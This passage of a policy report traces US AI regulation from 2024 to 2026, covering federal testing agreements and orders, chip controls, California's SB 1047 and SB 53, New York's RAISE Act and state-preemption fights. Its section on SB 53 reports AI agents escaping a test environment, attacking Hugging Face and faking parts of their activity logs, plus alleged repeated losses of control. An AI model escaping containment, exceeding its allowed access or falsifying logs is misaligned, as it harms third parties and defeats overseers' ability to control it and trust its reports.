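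### CAISI and its testing agreements

Under Trump, the Commerce Department kept one part of Biden's approach, the AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department had founded the institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards.

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It focuses on national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

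Unlike Biden's order, these agreements let CAISI examine the models itself instead of relying on the developers' test results. But a developer can decline to take part, and Commerce founded the centre without a statute, so a future secretary could close it just as easily.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Senior officials warned Wall Street executives about it, and the administration began work on an order that would make advance testing more systematic. Officials from several departments negotiated the text for weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

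Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some of the executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

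Among other companies, OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Anthropic had also indicated its approval. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured it too. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 others on the populist right had just asked for a much stronger measure, compulsory testing of advanced models.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a slightly different version without a ceremony. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the signed order gives the government 30 days of early access instead of 90 and adds the Commerce Department to the agencies consulted. The last-minute lobbying therefore seems to have shortened the review but did not prevent it. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", but his signing of the order suggests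 that he could tolerate a voluntary scheme if the review was short enough.

The new Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), differs from Biden's order in nearly every respect.

| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a compute threshold | Those with advanced cyber abilities, according to classified tests |
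| **Who sets the threshold** | The Commerce secretary | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| **What the government receives** | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model, up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| **Legal force** | Compulsory | Voluntary |

A test of a model's abilities avoids the drift that affects a fixed compute threshold, but outsiders cannot check a classified test. In an interview for *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government. He was thinking of Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order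 but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

The administration then kept the testing framework secret. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called this "baffling" and said the country could not have secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

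Order 14409 says that it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models, but other laws can have a similar effect. Fortune reports that in June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It made them available again after working with the company to strengthen their security. The executive branch thus acted as a veto player over a release without a new law, in the same month that Trump promised not to require permission. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would improvise terms for each model.

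### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

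The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
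| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The commitments leave the companies considerable freedom. They have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are internal. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but not the law. Its customers may never learn how the audit went unless the company or the government publishes the results.

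Musk and Zuckerberg had both spoken to Trump before he cancelled the May ceremony, yet their companies signed this accord. They may have objected less to outside scrutiny than to government officials doing it. That does not fully explain Musk's position, because xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests only two weeks before the cancelled ceremony. Perhaps he would accept an agreement that xAI could leave, but not an order that might become a licensing system.

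### Who could end the present arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could end it |
|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | The Commerce Department, or each developer for its own models |
| Order 14409 | The president; a developer can also decline to take part |
| White House Accord | The president, or each company for itself |
| Export controls on a model | The Commerce Department or the president; a court could also find them unlawful |

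Under the voluntary arrangements, companies have a formal right to refuse, which they lack in Congress or the Council of the EU. Each company can refuse only for itself, so a refusal by Meta would not release Google. The right may also be weaker than it appears, because a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it. The president's position is stronger, because he can withdraw from an arrangement or replace it without asking anyone.

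Binding reporting duties on frontier developers now come from states such as California and New York, while members of Congress have proposed federal ones.

### Chip makers and cloud providers

All these measures rely heavily on developers to tell the government what they are training. The companies that sell or rent AI chips could provide a separate check. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months requires roughly 32,000 H100 chips, and nobody can buy or rent that many without a large supplier noticing. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and a few cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent them out on this scale.

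If these companies had to report every very large sale or rental, officials could list the organisations able to train a frontier model and ask each what it was doing. The reports would show how much computing power an organisation had but not how it was used, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. A cloud provider could report more than a chip maker because it knows how long each customer uses its machines. A buyer might still hide by splitting its orders among subsidiaries, so the reports would have to identify who was behind each purchase.

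Biden's order took a step in this direction, but only for foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities, including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Biden based these provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act, so they did not depend on the disputed clause.

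Commerce proposed the customer-identification rule in January 2024 but did not finalize it before Biden left office. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. The identity checks rested on an older order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, so he could have revived them without a new order.

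A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a broader rule limiting exports of AI chips to most countries. Nvidia publicly attacked it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### Locating chips

Governments could also require checks on where chips are, mainly to detect smuggling to countries under export controls. One method is for a chip to exchange messages with a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.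 The method therefore works best for confirming that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be, and it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

In May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location before exporting them. That year, Nvidia argued against building secret access or remote "kill switches" into chips, because hackers could exploit them. A location check does not need a kill switch, though a company may reasonably fear that a requirement for the first will lead to a requirement for the second. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. This weakened the argument that such checks were impractical but did not settle whether they should be compulsory.

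### Nvidia and the defense bill

Supporters of chip controls often try to put them in the annual defense bill, because Congress passes one every year. The House and the Senate adopt separate versions, then their negotiators agree on a common text. A provision in only one version survives only if the other chamber's negotiators accept it.

In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the bill for fiscal year 2026. The act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Companies would have had to certify facts about their orders to show compliance, which would have given the government some of the sales information discussed above. The House version had no such provision.

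Nvidia lobbied against the measure, saying that the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve foreign ones. Microsoft, a large buyer that stood to gain from priority, supported it. The White House sided with Nvidia, and in December the negotiators left the provision out of the defense bill. Senators who favoured it could have voted against the whole bill, but that would have meant opposing military pay and weapons programmes over a rule on chip sales. The bill's urgency worked against the provision's supporters, because they wanted the rest of the bill to pass and their opponents could wait. In the 2026 negotiations on the AI Act, by contrast, the European Parliament could use an urgent bill to press a separate demand.

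That same month, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, a decision that Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses. Although the sales required a change of policy, only the administration had to agree, just as only one chamber's negotiators had to refuse the GAIN AI Act for Nvidia to defeat it.

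## State governors: California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on frontier models in 2024 and 2025, each subject to a governor's veto. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators promised to rewrite it. Both governors are Democrats, and Democrats held large majorities in both legislatures, so the disagreements did not follow party lines.

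### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of those models adapted at a cost above $10 million. As with Biden's order, few if any existing models were large enough to be covered.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The text on LegiPlex also required developers to have an outside firm audit them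 every year from 2026, and let the state's attorney general see the full audit report.

The shutdown requirement alarmed developers of open models, because they cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Before the veto, Wiener narrowed it to models that companies "directly control" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

A developer that broke the rules and caused deaths, injuries or damage to property could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

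Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, after Anthropic sent legislators a list of objections. Developers would no longer have to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury. They would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. The attorney general could seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat, and a small board would replace the proposed regulator. Wiener said the changes answered concerns from Anthropic and others, which makes this the best-documented case of a company influencing the bill. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

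The bill passed the state senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly, the lower house, on 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, but members who miss a vote can add theirs afterwards, and the final count was 48 to 16. The senate accepted the amended text on 29 August.

### The campaign to win over Newsom

Newsom had until 30 September to decide. In California a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, so opponents needed him to act.

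| | Against SB 1047 | For SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic, with reservations; Elon Musk of xAI |
| **Investors and business groups** | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, California Chamber of Commerce | Few |
| **Members of Congress** | Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats | Few |
| **Researchers** | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
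| **Workers and performers** | Few | More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; more than 125 entertainers |

OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, collected founders' signatures against it. The eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom in August, before the Assembly had voted, and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes their intervention in a state bill as unusual.

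SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, and actors and directors including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams signed an open letter backing it. The union had a more immediate interest in other bills, which restricted the use of digital copies of performers. Newsom signed two of them on 17 September. The same day, he told a technology conference that he was worried about SB 1047's "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers.

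These letters and statements show who tried to influence Newsom, but it is harder to show who succeeded. Mission Local writes that he "listened" to the members of Congress, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contradicts two of their main arguments. He says that he disagrees with people who see no problem to solve, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress fails to act.

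Newsom had a closer connection to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticized the bill in an August article. On the day of the veto, he announced that she would help lead an expert group on frontier models. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Her appointment shows that Newsom valued her advice, but he may have chosen her because he already agreed with her.

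### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and should keep pace with the technology.

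Newsom's complaint about size fits poorly with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to widen the law, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom didn't mention audits, the shutdown requirement or fines for causing harm in his veto message, yet SB 53 left out all three. He may have disliked those provisions more than he admitted. Legislators may instead have dropped them mainly to satisfy the companies, in which case comparing the veto message with SB 53 reveals less about his views.

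### Why legislators did not override the veto

Overriding a veto in California requires two thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with more than 27 votes, but it had passed the Assembly with 48, six short of an override. Supporters would have had to gain those six votes from the 16 Assembly members who had not voted or the 16 who had voted no.

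The calendar also made an override harder. The legislature had finished its work for the year on 31 August, so members would have had to interrupt their campaigns for the November elections and return to the capital to vote against a governor from their own party. The legislature may consider a veto for only 60 days, not counting joint recesses, according to a notice in the California State Assembly (2024) agenda. But the two-year session ended on 30 November, and unfinished bills expired then.

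Two thirds of each house can override a Californian governor's veto, but the legislature last did so around 1980, during Jerry Brown's first period as governor. Legislators need the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills each year, and the governor can also strike individual items from the budget. Wiener started work on a new bill instead.

### SB 53, a bill that Newsom would sign

The expert group gave Wiener a guide to what the governor might accept. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks, as well as incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, he added disclosure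 and reporting duties based on the group's work.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must follow that framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.

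SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for taking too little care. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking the promises in its published framework, but the company decides what to promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law required them to change relatively little.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

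SB 53 was weakened before it reached the governor. A plan to require outside audits from 2030 was dropped in September. In the San Francisco Public Press, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. A later investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), found that late amendments had also limited the bill's whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer who notices a danger by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

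Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI supported it only after he had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047, and called it a blueprint for other states.

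On the scale from the worked example, SB 1047 was at about 7, because it combined compulsory testing by developers with outside audits. SB 53 was at about 4, and the status quo was 0. A governor who prefers 0 to 7 must have an ideal point below 3.5, and one who prefers 4 to 0 must have one above 2. If Newsom's was 3, he would have accepted anything up to 6, and Wiener could have asked for more. But this calculation infers Newsom's preferences from his decisions, which Ganghof warns against, and assumes that he wanted the same thing in both years. Wiener also had to keep the legislature's support while the companies lobbied its members, and after one veto he had good reason to ask for less than the most Newsom might accept.

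### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with more than two thirds of each house voting in favour. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Technology companies and trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it, and an industry-funded political committee began a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

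A governor of California receives most important bills after the legislature has gone home, and can only accept or refuse them. New York's governor has more room to bargain. Legislative leaders can wait months before sending the governor a bill they have passed, which leaves time for talks. The governor may then sign it on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year.

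Hochul used this method when she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She complained in an accompanying memorandum that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature passed the amendments by 11 March, and she signed them on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Much of the new text came from SB 53.

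| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs; some cheaper models derived from these | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
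| **Safety plan** | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| **Release of a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
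| **Who supervises** | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| **Disclosure of owners** | No | Yes | No |
| **Start** | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The sponsors' most important loss was the ban on releasing a dangerous model. The original text would have let the state argue in court that a developer should have held a model back. Under the amended law, a developer that publishes an adequate plan and follows it can release the model.

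The move from computing costs to revenue changes who has to comply. The June text would have fully covered a well-funded start-up that spent $200 million on training but earned only $50 million a year, whereas the amended law would exempt it from the main duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the June text applied only to large developers. The amended law also gives smaller frontier developers some duties.

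The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, a higher fine for repeat offences and an office that can write detailed rules. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat fine of $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The new office could be the most valuable of these gains because it can adjust parts of the regime without going back to the legislature, as the European Commission can with delegated acts.

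Chapter amendments come close to making the governor the agenda setter. Hochul could offer a text of her own, and the sponsors had to weigh it against a veto that would leave the state with no law. She still had to give some ground, which suggests that a veto would have been politically risky for her too, since the bill had overwhelming support in the legislature and she faced re-election in 2026.

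Signing first also exposed her to a risk, because the June text became law and would have taken effect in the spring of 2026 if legislators had broken their promise. The reversion point had moved from no duties to strict ones, which weakened the governor's position for about three months. The legislature kept its word. Its members would need her signature on many other bills, and if they had cheated her once, she would probably have insisted on changes before signing the next one.

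### SB 53 meets a real incident

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, critics accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had rated a new coding model a high cybersecurity risk, and the critics argued that it released the model without the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored the law, was unimpressed by this defence, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The dispute shows a difficulty with holding companies to rules they write themselves, because a vague framework is harder to break.

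A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which a California State Assembly committee analysis sets out. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack fell far short of the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

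The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This clause might have applied, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack. The state evidently read the clause more narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes from the case that the law needs better requirements for sharing information.

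Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its broader definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that last condition, so it is not certain that the bill would have covered it. Wiener was also running for Congress, which gave him a reason to defend his original bill. But SB 1047 would at least have required a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training began, a stage at which SB 53 imposes few duties.

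OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about SB 53 and on 21 August asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, though it proposed a narrow definition of reportable incidents. It had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now wants states to adopt compatible rules that can later become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one set of rules to fifty, which would explain part of OpenAI's change in position even without the attack.

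On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. No court has yet examined these claims. If they are accurate, the state learned little from the reporting system that Newsom had signed into law and had to rely on its general powers.

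### Audits return

Illinois was the first state to require the outside audits that Newsom had blocked. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The law follows the California and New York model but adds a yearly independent audit of large developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). OpenAI supported it. At the signing, Pritzker blamed the lack of federal rules on politicians "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

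This kind of audit checks whether a company does what it promised, which does not necessarily involve testing the model for dangerous abilities.

Newsom changed course on 9 September 2026, when he signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 2029. As Xinhua describes them, both laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. OpenAI supported the laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

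Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites recent apparent attempts to make biological weapons with the help of AI, and agents that had worked together to defeat security measures. In 2024 Newsom had said he wanted a law based on evidence. The order suggests that the incidents had moved his ideal point towards stricter rules. Unlike the earlier calculation, this inference also rests on his own stated reasons.

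Governor Newsom's office announced further steps towards compulsory standards on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An executive order directs state agencies, but binding private developers to a shutdown requirement would require a statute or a power the legislature has already granted. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor can revoke the order without asking the legislature, and can also veto any bill that would make it permanent.

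## Attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

While the governors of California and New York decided which AI bills to sign, some technology companies and their allies in Washington tried to take the decision away from the states. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption, so a single act of Congress could have spared companies from campaigning in all fifty states. Because this required a new law, supporters of state rules only had to block it. Congress considered preemption twice in 2025 and rejected it both times. President Trump then pursued part of the same aim by executive order.

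### A ban in a budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the year's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, that regulated AI models or systems, with a few exceptions. The bill contained no federal safety duties to replace the state ones. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that more than 1,000 AI bills were then before state legislatures.

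The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it.

Republicans chose a budget bill because it needed fewer votes in the Senate. They had 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats to reach the 60 votes required for an ordinary bill. A budget bill can pass under a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. With the vice president breaking a tie, 50 Republicans were enough.

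Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision in a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether a provision breaks the rule. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have broken it, because such a ban neither raises nor spends federal money.

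Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, requiring states to suspend their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband grants. His early drafts seemed to put at risk a state's share of the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD). The final version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025), though critics argued that its wording could still affect BEAD grants.

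The parliamentarian allowed this approach, but it weakened the moratorium because a state could now keep its laws by turning down the money. It also lost Cruz support in his own party. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and others thought their states already had valuable AI laws. Reconciliation had freed Cruz from needing seven Democratic votes, but meeting its conditions gave some Republicans a new reason to oppose the moratorium.

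### The coalition against the moratorium

Democrats opposed the moratorium from the start, so its critics mainly needed to persuade Republicans. According to the privacy group EPIC, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organisations.

| Opponents | What they wanted to protect | Members of Congress likely to listen |
|---|---|---|
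| Attorneys general of both parties | Their power to enforce state law | Senators from their own states, some of them former attorneys general, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri |
| Governors, including 17 Republicans led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | State authority | Republicans who favour states' rights |
| Child-safety groups and parents | Rules on chatbots and sexual images | Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Hawley, and Democrats such as Ed Markey |
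| Musicians and record companies | Tennessee's 2024 law against copying a performer's voice | Blackburn |
| Populists such as Steve Bannon | Limits on large technology companies | Hawley, Blackburn and Greene |
| AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | State bills on frontier models | Democrats, and Republicans worried about security |

The last column shows which legislators had reasons to listen to each group, not which ones the group persuaded. Blackburn had obvious reasons to listen to three of the groups. She represented Nashville's music industry, had co-written a bill on children's safety online, and often criticised technology companies. She also had her own reasons to defend state powers, since she announced in August that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

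State officials disagreed about the moratorium. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it, but his attorney general signed the letter against it. AI developers also disagreed. Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take over from the states, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt.

### Why the vote was closer than 99 to 1

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise: a five-year moratorium that would spare laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that companies could describe almost any such law as a burden. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. She joined Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and the Democrats Markey and Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision (Route Fifty, *Senate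 overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the moratorium.

The compromise had a real chance a day before the vote, even though the result looks like a consensus. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Because the moratorium was already in the text, opponents needed a majority to remove it, and a tie would not have been enough. The 47 senators in the Democratic group needed four Republicans. Collins and Hawley had come out against the moratorium, which brought the opposition to 49. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents would have needed two more Republicans, and the exemptions in the compromise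 were designed to keep such senators on Cruz's side.

Once Blackburn had changed sides, the moratorium was almost certain to lose, so other Republicans had little reason to vote for an unpopular provision. Cruz himself voted to delete it. The 99 votes for deletion therefore include senators who had been willing to accept a five-year ban.

Opponents could also threaten the rest of the bill. The Senate passed it without the moratorium by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House then approved it by 218 to 214, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. One more Republican vote against it in the Senate, or two in the House, would have defeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the moratorium was a major sticking point for some conservatives. Republican leaders wanted to send Trump the bill by 4 July, and keeping the moratorium would have put his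 tax cuts at considerable risk.

### The defense bill of late 2025

In November 2025, Republican leaders looked for another must-pass bill that they could use to override state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering the annual defense bill. Nvidia was trying to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the same bill. Trump publicly asked Congress to include a single federal AI standard in the defense bill or pass it separately.

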